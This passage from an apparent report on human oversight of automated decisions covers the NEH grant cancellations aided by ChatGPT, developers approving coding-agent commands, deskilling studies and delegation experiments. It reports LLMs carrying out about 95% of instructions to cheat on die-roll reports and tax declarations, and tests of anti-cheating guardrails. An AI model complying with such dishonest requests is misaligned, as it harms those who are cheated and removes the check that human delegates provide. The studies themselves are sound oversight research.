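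### The final say and the cost of mistakes

| | NaviHealth | Utah, phase 1 | Utah, phase 3 | Penda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say | Company reviewers, under pressure to match the estimate | A doctor | The AI system, unless it passes the case on | The clinician |
| Who may notice an error | The patient, her family and the staff treating her | The reviewing doctor, pharmacist or patient | The pharmacist or patient, and a doctor if the case is in the sample | The clinician, prompted by the LLM |
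| Who bears the cost first | The patient, who pays for care or goes without | The patient's health | The patient's health | The patient's health |

In all of these arrangements, a mistake affects the patient first, but the company's incentive to find it depends on the kind of mistake. An insurer loses money when a stay lasts too long, and NaviHealth's targets would bring the stay to a manager's attention. If a stay ends too early, the insurer saves money and may never learn of the mistake unless the patient appeals. In Utah, an unnecessary referral takes up a Doctronic doctor's time, while a wrong renewal may harm someone months later without anyone tracing it back to the company. Regulators therefore have more reason to look for early discharges and wrong renewals than for mistakes the companies already have a financial reason to find.

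Penda's arrangement makes it easier to say who decided, because the clinician sees the patient and chooses the treatment. But if a clinic kept a record of every warning, she might follow doubtful ones to avoid blame. Sterz and colleagues feared the same of reviewers who must explain their overrides. She would still have the final say, but like NaviHealth's case managers, she would have a personal reason to agree with the machine.

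## The humanities grants that ChatGPT helped to cancel

In the first three days of April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded for books, archives, museums and teaching. The grants were worth over $100 million. Two officials from outside the agency drew up the final list, partly by asking OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT questions. Neither had experience in the humanities or in awarding grants, whereas the doctors who review renewals in Utah know about medicine.

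Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued, and a federal judge in New York ruled in their favour on 7 May 2026. Her 143-page *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) quotes enough emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony for a reader to follow the decision to cancel the grants almost step by step.

### How the list came about

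An application to NEH normally goes through a panel of experts, the agency's staff and a council of private citizens before the chairperson decides. NEH almost never cancels a grant it has awarded. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, and those involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "gender ideology" and "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a broad term for efforts to include people whom institutions have historically shut out. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

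On 12 March NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new unit in the president's office that was looking for spending to cut. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. He took the short description of each project from NEH's spreadsheet and gave it to ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He also told it to "Respond factually in less than 120 characters" and to start with "Yes." or "No." before explaining briefly. The sheet of answers has more than 1,100 rows.

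Fox did not tell ChatGPT what DEI meant, and he admitted he was unsure what definition it used. Nobody can calculate an error rate for these answers, because nobody had decided what a correct answer would be. The words "at all" also meant that even a slight connection to DEI was enough, and a book attacking diversity programmes relates to DEI as much as a book defending them.

ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws, recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition. It also answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and its explanation only summarised the project and added "#DEI".

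McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from Fox's repeated questions that he wanted a yes, but nobody tested this. If Fox put each description into a separate conversation, ChatGPT may have had access to only one question at a time, although the wording alone could have encouraged a yes. ChatGPT gave each explanation after its verdict, as the prompt required, so the explanations are weak evidence of how it reached the verdicts.

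### One anthology, from description to letter

One of the grants supported an anthology of Soviet Jewish fiction. The text about it changed as it moved through the process.

| Stage | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Title | *In the Shadow of the Holocaust: Short Fiction by Jewish Writers from the Soviet Union* |
| Description given to ChatGPT | A project about how to bear witness, remember the victims and go on living afterwards |
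| ChatGPT's answer | Yes, because the anthology "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust" and highlights "witnessing, memory, and resilience" |
| Label in the spreadsheet | #DEI |
| Standard cancellation letter | The grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" |

ChatGPT's explanation is a fair summary of the book, though it is longer than the 120 characters Fox allowed. It does not explain why a book about Jewish writers and the Holocaust should count as DEI, or why that would justify taking the money back. Fox copied such explanations word for word into the "DEI Rationale" column of his lists of grants to cancel.

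The standard letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It claimed that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, but DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken them. Like the people who received Robodebt notices, the grant holders could not see the step they most needed to challenge.

If ChatGPT judged a grant to be related to DEI, that was enough to get it cancelled, since Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep. Several hundred grants without a DEI mark also lost their funding. DOGE's lists included 1,477 grants to cancel, and McMahon counted 1,057 cancelled grants that carried the mark. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

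Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted to cancel anything that did not fit the new administration's priorities. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, described the aim as "a clean slate". ChatGPT may therefore have supplied reasons for many cancellations that would have happened anyway.

### What the people involved could do

Fox and Cavanaugh could have saved the anthology at any point before the letters went out. Cavanaugh testified that they read none of the applications and did not look at the projects' websites. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation.

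This differs from the nominal review of the caseworker who cannot open the pay slips. Fox and Cavanaugh could have changed the result, and they lacked information mainly because they did not look for it. They also lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. Fox testified that he was searching for more grants to terminate, so he had little reason to look for mistaken yeses.

McDonald's review was closer to a formality. As NEH's chairperson, he had legal authority over its grants, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced the explanations. On 31 March, Fox wrote to him that DOGE was under "pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no pressure from the White House, and called the message a tactic to speed things up.

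On 1 April McDonald asked DOGE to spare every project whose "DEI Rationale" made clear that it had no DEI component. He added in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff then wrote the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside NEH.

When lawyers later showed McDonald individual grants, he disagreed with how several had been classified, including one for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, and another for teaching about the Holocaust at a Catholic university. He still described himself as "the final decider", but McMahon did not accept this, partly because McDonald could not explain why some grants were kept and others cancelled.

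TribLive gives a less sympathetic account, in which NEH's leaders offered little resistance and McDonald agreed to let DOGE cancel the grants. Both accounts can be true, since McDonald objected to part of the list but also wanted a fresh start and let DOGE use his name. Refusing might not have saved any grants, but DOGE would have found it harder to present the decision as his.

### The "chosen instrument"

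The government did not dispute that it had cancelled grants because they seemed related to DEI. It argued, among other things, that ChatGPT, rather than the government, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE picked the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers, so it could not treat them as the work of an independent party. She compared the government to a lawyer who blames ChatGPT for invented cases in a court filing.

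Fox's testimony weakened the defence further. Asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he agreed with ChatGPT and said the film was "focused on a singular race". He also admitted that he had done nothing to prevent racial discrimination in how ChatGPT applied the term DEI.

McMahon's general rule is that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in an official action, they become the government's own under the Constitution, so an agency cannot create a responsibility gap by blaming its software. The question was simpler than in *SCHUFA*, where one company calculated the score and another refused the loan, because Fox both wrote the prompt and used the answers. OpenAI was not a defendant. The question would be harder if an outside company had designed the test and the agency knew little about it.

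Once the answers counted as the government's, they could be used as evidence against it. NEH grants pay for the recipients' own work, so McMahon held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by withdrawing money from views it disliked. McMahon also held that penalising grants for their association with the previous administration violated the amendment.

She also found that the government had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex to select grants. Two projects about veterans illustrate this. ChatGPT answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature. It explained the second answer by saying that the programme "focuses on veterans", although both projects did.

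### The staff had no authority

McMahon also held that the cancellations were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the legal powers of the people who made them. Congress gave authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, not to DOGE, and the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". The presidential orders the government relied on also left decisions to agency heads.

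This finding does not depend on Fox and Cavanaugh's use of ChatGPT. They would have had no power to cancel a grant even if they had spent a month reading every application. The constitutional findings do not depend on ChatGPT either. The same objections would have applied if McDonald had gone through the list by hand and rejected projects because they concerned Black or Jewish people.

### What the ruling leaves open

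The opinion does not forbid agencies from using LLMs when they manage grants. NEH might use one to find overdue financial reports, have a staff member check each result, and let the chairperson decide what to do. McMahon's reasoning does not seem to rule this out. She also accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants.

The opinion does not settle how carefully an official must check an LLM's answer before acting on it. The plaintiffs came closer to this question when they claimed that cancelling the grants without considering them individually was "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions made without proper reasons. McMahon did not decide that claim, because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds.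 It therefore remains open whether an agency may lawfully rely on a 120-character answer for a permitted purpose.

The practical result is also incomplete. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The plaintiffs had not asked her to order payment, and she noted that a demand for money might need a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims. *A Federal Judge Ruled the NEH Grant Terminations Unconstitutional* (Cummings, 2026) reported on 20 May that the money had not moved, but this source is a single blog post. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* still listed the case as ongoing in June.

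Payment would not repair all of the damage. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing about a temple theft, alleged that NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job for a grant that DOGE cancelled before it began. TribLive reported that some projects had to close.

### What the lawsuit brought to light

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of its decision. None of them mentioned ChatGPT or explained how the government had chosen which grants to cancel. McMahon ordered it to produce more and allowed discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. About 3,700 more documents followed.

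The emails and testimony changed the outcome of at least one claim. Early in the case, in 2025, McMahon did not think the plaintiffs were likely to prove that DOGE acted without authority. By 2026 she had emails in which McDonald deferred to Fox, and testimony that DOGE had overruled McDonald. The plaintiffs had filed these materials in March, and American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists depositions from Wolfson, McDonald and both DOGE officials.

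The prompt was useful evidence because it recorded Fox's test in his own words at the time he applied it. Fox asked only about DEI, so the government could not convincingly claim that he had been comparing the projects' merit. The court needed the emails and testimony to determine who had the final say, because the prompt could not show that.

The case offers some evidence on whether people working without ChatGPT would have left as clear a record, because people made several of the choices unaided. Fox's list of search words survived, and it shows his criteria as plainly as the prompt does. The decisions to spare a grant are harder to explain. For instance, McDonald did not know why a project on the records of Jewish federations had kept its grant.

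Some of the officials' conversations have disappeared. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. McMahon criticised the government for its record-keeping but refused to penalise it, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone deleted them to keep them out of court.

An official has to write a prompt down but can give a colleague the same instruction aloud. Yet Fox could have deleted his ChatGPT conversations and kept only a column of yeses and noes. NEH's normal human review probably leaves a better account of why a project deserves money than ChatGPT's single sentences do. Whether a court can reconstruct a decision seems to depend mostly on which records officials must keep and whether anyone can force them to hand those over.

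The record of a uniform process also helped the grant holders act together. The government opposed a class action, arguing that the court would have to examine whether each grant really concerned DEI. McMahon answered that the label's accuracy did not matter, because DOGE had treated it as a reason to cancel either way. She found a class action appropriate, so one case could cover a whaling museum, a scholar of Roman law and hundreds of other recipients who might never have heard of one another. By contrast, Robodebt recipients who won at the tribunal had changed only their own debts.

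## Developers who approve the work of coding agents

When ChatGPT linked a grant to DEI, a person still had to copy the answer into a spreadsheet and send the letter. A coding agent does the work itself. It reads and changes a program's files and runs commands on the developer's computer, sometimes asking for permission first. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

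### One working session

Suppose a developer has to change the city's rent software so that it ignores one-off holiday payments. She describes the problem to the agent, tells it to leave the payment records alone and asks for a plan. She approves its proposal to find the income calculation, add an exception for payments labelled "holiday", and write and run some tests.

A coding agent asks a developer for permission before it edits code or runs a command. Each time, she sees the proposed edit or command and can approve it, refuse it or tell the agent to stop asking about that kind of command. Most requests are harmless, such as searching a folder. The fortieth request would empty a database that her colleagues also use, and it looks much like the other thirty-nine. At the end, she sees a summary, the changed code and a message that all the tests have passed.

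The code is still wrong because some employers add a little holiday pay to every payslip. For their workers, holiday pay is regular income, but the new exception leaves it out. The agent's tests rest on the same mistaken assumption as its code. To notice the error, the developer has to know something about payroll or read the code closely enough to ask about holiday pay.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four forms of oversight. The developer in this session used all four, setting limits in advance, agreeing on a plan with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The interviewees also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

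The developer is both the agent's user and its overseer. She wants the fix finished quickly, but she should be willing to refuse commands the agent proposes, even though each refusal delays her own work.

### From approving steps to watching for trouble

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of usage data, found that experienced users of Claude Code let the agent proceed without asking for approval of each step more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, a turn being one stretch of work in response to a message. In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to Anthropic's summary of the findings.

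Developers who have approved hundreds of harmless commands may turn off the approval prompts. This could mean that they stop paying attention and, for example, answer email while the agent works. It could also mean that they move from being "in the loop", where they approve each action, to being "on the loop", where they watch for signs of trouble. Digital Watch, in *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, favours the second interpretation because experienced users interrupt more often when something seems unusual.

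The interruption figures can't settle this. A new user who dislikes a command can refuse it when the agent asks for approval, but a user who has turned off approval requests can only interrupt. If new users refused a command in another 4% of turns, both groups would be stopping the agent equally often. Users may also interrupt because they have changed their minds or remembered another instruction. According to the study, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

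### A dangerous command among the prompts

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

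Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 89% of them. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had been reviewing the check's decisions, they would have caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so their c in the review formula would be about 5%. They might have done better if they had only a few requests to read. The article does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked, so readers cannot tell from it whether the check makes fewer errors overall.

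The experiment is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands, but the exact rate may not apply to everyday work because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, though testers who answered more than 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its own product.

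Users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Plans come up less often than permission requests and concern what the developer wants. Some of those rejections may be changes of mind, but they suggest that people still exercise judgement when a question seems worth answering.

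By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission requests. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default on several of its subscription plans. On those plans, Claude Code now runs most actions without asking and returns to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. New users therefore start on the loop, a position that experienced users had gradually chosen for themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

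### Twice the changes for each reviewer

A colleague usually reviews the code before it goes live. The developer submits her changes as a pull request, which the colleague can question, approve or reject. Unlike her, the colleague did not ask for the fix and may never have interacted with the agent.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests an active developer submitted each month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026.

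The company had also hired, so its total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, which roughly doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to receive:

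| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes in total, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines. Reviewers were probably reading less closely, since they had more changes to judge but commented on no more of them. Some of the approvals without comment may still have followed a careful reading of good code.

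To make up for the lost human reviews, the company expanded automated review from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. Perhaps the lost human reviews had caught few serious errors. But these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code will be harder to maintain in two years, so He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

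It is less certain how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The researchers' more cautious estimate is an increase of 46% rather than a doubling. The reviewers' workload grew either way. The company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so large gains were more likely there than at most companies.

Human review has not declined as much at every organisation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI-related code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for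 both kinds of pull request.

### How oversight could weaken the overseer

More reviewers would help with the volume, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also erodes the abilities that oversight requires. Applying Bainbridge's irony of automation, they say that a developer who leaves the coding to an agent gets less practice at looking for evidence, comparing solutions and finding her own mistakes, and knows less about the program when she has to step in.

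Approval fatigue can set in within a single afternoon, faster than a developer loses a skill. A developer who knows why emptying a shared database is dangerous may still approve the command because she has stopped reading the requests. A break might solve that, but it would not restore a skill she had lost over several months or teach her one she had never learned.

Mitchell and colleagues add a third step, a possible feedback loop that they describe but do not measure. Developers of AI systems often use people's approvals as training data or as a measure of success. If tired users approve confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, training may produce more of them, which would make careful review even harder.

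A person can also have too much to check and too little to do on the same day. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth points out that these problems call for nearly opposite remedies. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. To illustrate the danger of too little practice, he uses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over from the autopilot at high altitude and stalled the plane.

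### What studies of skill have measured

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards.

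That would be a serious loss, because doctors would miss one in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the software, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload in the second period could have caused some of the fall.

A later trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used the AI software. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

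| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant improvement was among the less experienced doctors while they used the software. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28.3% to about 23% is within the margin of error.

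The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while still using it on others, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the software, since it had not helped them find more growths.

A doctor using this software still guides the camera and looks at every image. A developer may hand over much more to a coding agent, so her skills could fade faster than the colonoscopy studies suggest. But she still has to read code to review it, which gives her some practice.

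Most experiments with AI assistance in coding and other tasks involve people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several. In one by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish their tasks significantly faster. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment with 211 participants, by contrast, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations.

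How people used the AI may explain the difference. In both experiments, those who used it to understand the material did better than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, and the more motivated ones may have asked for more explanations. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, has the same weakness. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) also distinguishes AI that replaces practice from AI that supports it. It uses the records of 10,419 competitive programmers, but Yao had to infer who used AI from patterns in their submissions.

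These studies support Mitchell and colleagues' argument more strongly for beginners than for experts. A junior developer who always asks for finished code may never learn to spot the payroll error. None of the studies shows that experienced developers get worse at finding errors after months of using an agent. A company could test this by giving experienced developers code with planted errors before they start using an agent and again a year later, and comparing their results with those of colleagues who had not used one.

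### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for companies that build agents and organisations that use them. Most of the evidence they cite comes from other kinds of work.

| Remedy | What it could mean for the developer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making people think first | She writes down how the program should treat holiday pay before she sees the agent's plan | An experiment with AI advice found less over-reliance |
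| Asking for fewer decisions | She reviews a finished set of changes together, and software checks routine properties | Users reject many more plans than single commands |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Her employer plants errors and counts how many she finds | Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way |
| Practice and training | She regularly writes code without the agent | Mostly indirect, from studies of learning and loss of skill |
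| Breaks and rotation | She reviews for a limited time, then does something else | Research on attention, and aviation rules on working hours |
| Separating the roles | Someone who does not need the fix approves it | Mainly an argument about incentives |

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran the experiment on making people think first, which concerned AI advice on separate decisions. There are signs that people dislike systems designed this way. Extra questions could also add to approval fatigue, so this remedy probably works only if the agent asks for far fewer approvals.

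Anthropic's figures on plans partly support asking developers for fewer decisions. But the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to assume that an agent would do exactly what its plan described. The plan for the rent software was short and sensible, and the payroll error was visible only in the details of the code.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when a reviewer misses planted errors, her employer could give her a break, a different task or more training. They also propose tracking how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure, like a caseworker who overrides a few recommendations at random.

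Mitchell and colleagues distinguish agents from search engines in answer to critics who might expect people to adapt to both in the same way. They argue that a search engine only returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions she must authorise while its work continues. They accept that better tools would help, but they don't think an explanation on the screen can make up for exhaustion or missing expertise. The automated check in Anthropic's test is stronger evidence for tools because it caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. But it checked for dangerous actions, and an exception for holiday pay is not dangerous in that sense.

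The colleague who reviews the pull request may be the better safeguard against mistakes like that. Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping the reviewer separate from the person who benefits from approval, and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The company in He and colleagues' study had separate reviewers, but its target gave them less reason to review carefully, because a reviewer who spent an afternoon finding the payroll error in someone else's code would have added nothing to his own count of merged pull requests.

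## Experiments in which people let machines act for them

The developer who asked an agent to fix the rent software wanted the work done honestly. People can also give a machine a task in which they could gain by cheating, or one in which their interests conflict with those of a group. Researchers have studied both situations with simple games played for small sums of money. In most of these games, a participant gives an instruction and can't change it afterwards, so the human is out of the loop. The delegate that carries out the instruction may be a simple program, an LLM or another person.

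### Reporting a die roll

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported each number and earned one US cent per point reported, whatever the die showed. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

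In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a program do it. The researchers gave them one of three ways to instruct the program:

- **Rules:** they entered the number to report for each possible roll. To cheat, they had to write, for instance, that the program should report a one as a six.
- **Training data:** they chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to imitate. One set was honest, one sometimes exaggerated and one always reported a six.
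- **A goal:** they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| Through rules | About 75% |
| Through training data | About 50% |
| Through a goal | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, using the program was optional. About half of those offered it used it, whichever kind of instruction it took, and their honesty rates were very similar to those in the first experiment.

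The 15% figure is close to what random choice would produce. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who set the dial at random would pick it about 14% of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle position because it looked like a reasonable compromise. The main result held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial to say how far the program should prioritise profit. People therefore probably did not just misread the labels, but carelessly choosing a middle position would also have raised the reported numbers.

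### Why a vague instruction makes cheating easier

Most people want to see themselves as honest and want others to see them that way too. Writing a rule that turns ones into sixes means spelling out the lie, but people who turn a dial towards profit never say which rolls the program should misreport. They can tell themselves that they only asked for a good result and that the program chose the method. Köbis and colleagues call this plausible deniability. Setting only a goal puts moral distance between people and the false report, though whether it makes them any less to blame is a philosophical question.

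A business can give a similar instruction. Köbis and colleagues mention rent-pricing software whose marketing promised "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker, RealPage, in 2024 over an alleged price-fixing scheme. A landlord can ask such software for higher rents without discussing prices with a competitor. Fox's question to ChatGPT about the humanities grants was vague too, and the government later tried to disown the answers.

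Deniability can't fully explain the results. The people who wrote rules had little to deny, yet their honesty was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps filling in a rule once feels less like lying than entering a false number after seeing the roll. The researchers also asked participants about feelings such as guilt and responsibility, but found no clear pattern in the answers. The experiments are better evidence that the form of the instruction affects cheating than of why it does.

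### What people asked for and what delegates did

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human delegate and once for a chatbot. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the result for rules. Independent raters put the share at 40%, mainly because they thought more of the instructions asked for partial cheating. There was no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human delegate.

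The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them more if they complied. Even so, these people fully carried out only about 40% of the requests to cheat fully by reporting a six every time, compared with about 95% for the LLMs.

Roughly 15% of the instructions asked for full cheating. For every 1,000 instructions, that gives:

| Delegate | Requests for full cheating | Fully carried out |
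|---|---|---|
| Person | 150 | 150 × 40% = 60 |
| LLM | 150 | 150 × 95% ≈ 143 |

Replacing human delegates with these LLMs would therefore more than double the amount of full cheating, even if nobody asked for more of it. Human delegates act as a check on the people instructing them because they can refuse dishonest instructions. Machines may also increase cheating simply because delegating to them is easy, so people do it more often.

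The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax on earnings. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned a dollar would keep 65 cents by declaring all of it and the whole dollar by declaring none. This time, participants asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked human delegates to. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human delegate to declare 85.0%.

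In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues break down what happened when someone asked a delegate to declare nothing:

| Delegate | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

People and machines were equally likely to declare the full income. The human delegates limited the cheating mostly by declaring part of the income instead of none, which still cost the Red Cross money.

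### Telling the model not to cheat

The researchers then tested guardrails, which were short messages against dishonesty. One was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness, another was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest prohibited misreporting. They put each message either in the system prompt, where a developer sets instructions for the model, or at the end of the user's instruction.

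Without a message, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The messages reduced cheating overall, but for the three newer models, only the outright ban at the end of the user's instruction made cheating less common than other responses. GPT-4, the oldest model, usually stopped cheating whichever message it received. In the tax task, every model except Llama behaved mostly honestly when any of the three messages came after the user's instruction.

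The most effective message would be hard to apply widely because it named the exact form of cheating. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, so the company would have to attach it automatically. But it can't write one for each of the thousands of different tasks its model handles. All four models came out in 2023 or 2024, so these percentages may not apply to newer ones.

Köbis and colleagues also suggest leaving people free not to delegate. In both the die-roll and tax studies with LLMs, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

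### The collective-risk dilemma

A false die report costs the other participants nothing, but one player's selfishness in the collective-risk dilemma can hurt the whole group, including that player. Researchers use this game to study problems such as climate change.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reaches 120 by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses their remaining units.

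An equal share is 20 units. Suppose the other five players each give 20, so that the pot holds 100 without the sixth player's contribution. She then has these options:

| She gives | Pot | She keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 122 | 18 |
| 20 | 120 | 20 |
| 18 | 118 | 10% of 22 = 2.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 10% of 40 = 4 |

Giving 20 is clearly best, but if one player gives 30, another can give 10 and keep 30. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, show that a player who gives less than another in the same group can always expect to end up with more, whether or not the group succeeds. So each player is tempted to hold back in the early rounds and hope the others make up the difference.

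A player who gives nothing and lets the group fail keeps only 4 units on average, so it can be worth giving up to 36 to save the group. But if everyone waits, they may run out of time. Six players can add at most 24 units a round, so after five rounds without contributions, everyone has to give the maximum in every remaining round. A player who no longer trusts the others to do that is better off giving nothing, and the group fails.

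### Choosing a delegate before the game

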